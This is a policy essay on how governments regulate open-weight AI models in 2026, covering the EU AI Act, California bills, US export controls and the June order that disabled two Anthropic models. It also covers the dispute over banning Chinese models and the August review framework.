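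Under the EU AI Act, a developer normally has to prepare technical documents for regulators, inform companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that releases the weights under a free and open-source licence only has to do the last two. This exemption doesn't apply if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, because the Act then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test such a model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

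By the usual estimate, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is at almost four times that compute limit. Kimi K2.5 is much stronger but falls below the limit, so compute is a rather poor guide to danger.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude models from the exemption if their licences restrict commercial use or limit the number of users. Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 therefore probably don't qualify. Mistral lobbied for lighter rules on open models, but the licence it has since written for its best model may disqualify that model from them.

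The Act's enforcement provisions for these models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, though it may struggle to collect from one with no business in Europe.

California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, a threshold no open model had reached at the time. Early drafts required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which alarmed open developers because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. State senator Scott Wiener then amended his bill so that the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled.

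Many opponents were not satisfied, because the bill also required developers to take reasonable care that their models would not help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The requirement covered copies that other people had altered, unless they had spent more than $10 million on the extra training. An open developer would have had to judge before release how others might alter its model and what the altered copies could do. That is a heavy duty, but OpenAI attempted something similar with gpt-oss a year later without being legally required to.

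Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it singled out expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It applies to developers of both open and closed models but does not require them to be able to shut their models down.

President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in an executive order, for advice on open weights. NTIA assessed their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to restrict them or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, but CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 closely resemble the monitoring NTIA recommended.

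Biden's last export rule, from January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, gives the backlash against SB 1047 as one reason for the exemption. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* gives a more practical reason, which is that nobody can contain weights after they are published. The Trump administration began withdrawing the rule in May 2025, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

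### How Washington switched off two closed models

The American government's most drastic action so far was against closed models. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that put its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreigner access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide that night.

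Anthropic chose to cooperate rather than go to court. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the government let a limited set of vetted users use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to an American computer and receives a reply. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that Anthropic said the letter gave no specific national security reason.

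The order took effect within hours because every request to these models went through Anthropic. A hospital in Lyon that ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines would have been unaffected. The consultancy inno3 saw the episode as evidence that openness makes users more resilient. But a government that discovers a serious danger in a model will want to stop its use overnight, which it can't do if the weights are open. The June order is a good argument against letting officials use this power without giving reasons, but a weaker argument against the power itself.

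### The threats against Chinese models

Within a week of Kimi K3's announcement, US officials were discussing penalties for its developer, Moonshot. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Kratsios also said Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not supply listed technology without a licence.

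Officials had considered broader measures in 2025. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists an official warning against using Chinese models, restrictions based on supply-chain law, and a plan to let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) repeats a claim by an anonymous source close to the administration that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. He also cites reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of Chinese companies' open models. He opposes an outright American ban, partly because Hugging Face had just needed a Chinese model to investigate a break-in it had suffered.

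### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July a group of technology companies led by Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against broad restrictions. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a count of 235 signatories on 2 August, including OpenAI, which had joined late. A copy of the letter from that August lists about 270, including Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia but not Anthropic.

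In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

| Subject | The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Open weights create rivalry in models, cloud services, chips and applications, and spread the gains | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Defence | Defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' | Attackers may gain more, especially in biology |
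| Safeguards | Many outsiders can find weaknesses and develop protections; a few closed models are single points of failure | Doubts that openness makes safeguards easier; nobody can monitor or withdraw published weights |
| Testing | Supports evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harms, and opposes premature restrictions | Wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed |

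The two sides hardly disagree on competition. Amodei even says banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition while doing nothing about his main security concerns.

They disagree over defence partly because they are discussing different dangers. The letter discusses cyberattacks but not biology. In a cyberattack, a defender can fix a program within days of someone finding the flaw. Amodei's example is a model that helps someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. A vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Both could be right about their own example, and if so, a single rule for all dangerous abilities would be a mistake.

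The letter treats developing a safeguard and keeping it in place as nearly the same problem. Open models help researchers develop safeguards, since O'Brien and colleagues could test their data filtering only by attacking models they fully controlled. But openness doesn't help keep safeguards in place, because anyone who holds the weights can remove whatever the developer added. Amodei still sees promise in safeguards for open models, citing the removable modules that AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

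The letter and Amodei's proposal differ most on testing. The letter's standard is too weak for the most capable open models, because a government that waits for demonstrated harm before acting can correct a mistake with a closed model but not with a published one. Amodei's proposal also has problems, since someone has to define "sufficiently capable" and tests can miss what an attacker will achieve with later tools. He would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and he acknowledges that testing would need to be global and include the Chinese government. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also favours mandatory testing, with Chinese models treated like any others.

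Most signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run models on. Mistral and Reflection develop open models, Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that do, and Uber and DoorDash buy AI and want lower prices. The signatures of OpenAI and Google are more surprising because both earn much more from closed models, though they publish some weights.

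Anthropic sells only closed models and loses customers to cheap open ones. Amodei rejected the measure that would have helped the company most directly, but the statement calls for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would slow Moonshot and other Chinese competitors. Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous abilities, so compulsory tests would probably be less of a burden for it than for a developer that does little such testing.

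### Whether open weights make AI ungovernable

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI and now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" in a post of 17 July (reproduced in onusoz, 2026). He suspected that some people like them for this reason, and compared the strategy to that of hill peoples who kept out of reach of states.

He also argued that free models discourage investment in better ones, and that a world dominated by them would probably end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism". Stout replies that private companies have long supplied free software such as Linux and earned money from products built around it. Lambert, whose newsletter signed the industry letter, accepts that open models will reduce investment in the leading laboratories. He thinks this is good for society because it gives people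 more time to solve hard problems and leaves less power with a few firms.

Stout's reply works less well for large models, which volunteers can't afford to train. But Ball's prediction is still too strong, since companies currently pay for nearly all the leading open models and have commercial reasons to do so.

His claim about governance is harder to dismiss. A regulator can order OpenAI to change a filter and check that it did, but it cannot list the people who have copies of K3, monitor their use, or recall the files. Many of these people also live outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

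Governance depends on testing as well as on recall and monitoring. Public bodies in Britain, America and Japan have tested open Chinese models without needing the developers to run them or give permission. An American official who wants to examine a closed model before release has to rely on the developer to cooperate. A regulator with its own copy of a model can also repeat a test on the same model years later.

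Governments can also use open models for their own work. Another article in Just Security argues that most governments and public-interest institutions will never be able to afford to build a leading model, so they will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. Ticino's translation service, which runs on Apertus, is a small example. A foreign government that relies on a closed American model has less control, as the June order showed.

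Ball's own forecast also weakens his claim. He expected the administration to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, by having agencies issue vague warnings about risks such as hidden backdoors. He thought this would lead every regulated business to avoid the models. If so, governments can control most lawful use of open weights fairly easily. They can't control people who would ignore any rule, but some of those people misuse closed models too.

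### Where rules can still act

Two articles in Lawfare, a national security law journal, examine how restrictions on open-weight models could work in practice. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

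A government has the most power over an open-weight model before release, when only the developer has the files. It can require tests, a delay or a staged release, or forbid publication, but only for companies within its jurisdiction. The US government cannot inspect K3's successor in Beijing, so it would have to persuade the Chinese government to require similar tests.

After a model's weights are released, governments can still try to restrict the services that host them. Lambert argues that nobody can effectively ban a digital product, especially for bad actors. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* disputes this, pointing out that users need a website such as Hugging Face to download the weights or a company such as Amazon to run them, and that an American ban could reach both.

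Who is right depends largely on the model's size. A one-gigabit home connection can download K3's files in about three and a half hours, but most people must rent a server to run the model, and the server's owner could refuse. GLM-5.3 needs much less hardware, and Muse Glimmer runs on a personal computer. A hosting ban would therefore work best against the largest models, at least until someone distils them into smaller ones. Foreign hosts would still offer the large models, and Ball warns that too much pressure on the big American cloud companies would drive start-ups to less reputable providers.

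Chip controls affect future models but not weights that have already been published. Amodei expects the controls to keep Chinese developers from overtaking American ones, and the November rule on rented data centres now extends this approach to chips outside China. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. Moonshot's record partly supports both views, since the company has built strong models with little compute but expects tighter controls to slow its releases.

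Governments can also set rules for users. The Atlantic Council notes that the federal government can refuse to buy particular AI products without stopping private companies from running public weights. Banks and hospitals would probably obey a stricter rule, because regulators already inspect them. Such rules can keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems, but they do little about misuse because, as Amodei observes, legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning cyberattacks.

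American law makes a complete ban difficult. Stout explains that putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what Americans may send to the company but would not stop them from downloading a public file. Export rules generally don't cover published software. The main emergency-powers statute exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, which the US Constitution protects.

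The US government could therefore enforce a ban on hosting and business use fairly well, but not a ban on having the files. Suppose 10,000 American organisations run K3 and 20 of them are criminal. If a ban stopped 95% of the lawful users and half the criminals, about 9,500 lawful users would lose the model and ten criminals would keep it. The ban would do more harm than good if the criminals use the model to write fraudulent emails. It could be justified if the model might help any of the 20 start a pandemic, although the ten who kept it would still be a grave danger. It would be better to test such a model before anyone published it.

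Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that a ban would also invite retaliation from abroad and weaken the incentive to innovate. It compares a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States.

### The August framework and the position in December

In June, Trump signed an executive order asking officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models. They had 60 days to do so and to develop a secret set of tests for hacking ability, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. They showed the result to industry on 4 August.

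Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The framework excludes open models, wherever they come from, and states that nothing in it restricts them once released. The White House did not publish the framework, so these details come from people who attended the briefings.

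The industry campaign may have influenced the exemption, which Tech Policy Press says came after it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that Nvidia's staff took part in the meetings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Kyle Chan of Brookings offered another explanation, telling Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If Chan is right, the government adopted the counterweight argument as a reason not to regulate.

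The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because the government reviews only the models that developers can still correct after release. A company could avoid review by publishing its weights immediately. Few would do so with their best model, and until now most American open models have been weaker than the closed ones already under review. The exemption will matter more if that changes.

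Ten days after the briefing, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. Even without the exemption, the framework would not have covered the model, because the framework depends on developers wanting good relations with Washington. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had already told companies they might extend the framework to open models. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still keeping the details secret.

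On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Several of these companies publish weights, so the auditors may examine American open models that the August framework leaves out.

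They will not examine Chinese models. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the president had turned down such cooperation. His refusal rules out, for now, the global testing Amodei wants. The US government had not banned Chinese open models by early December, and its main new restriction on the companies that make them was the November rule on chips.
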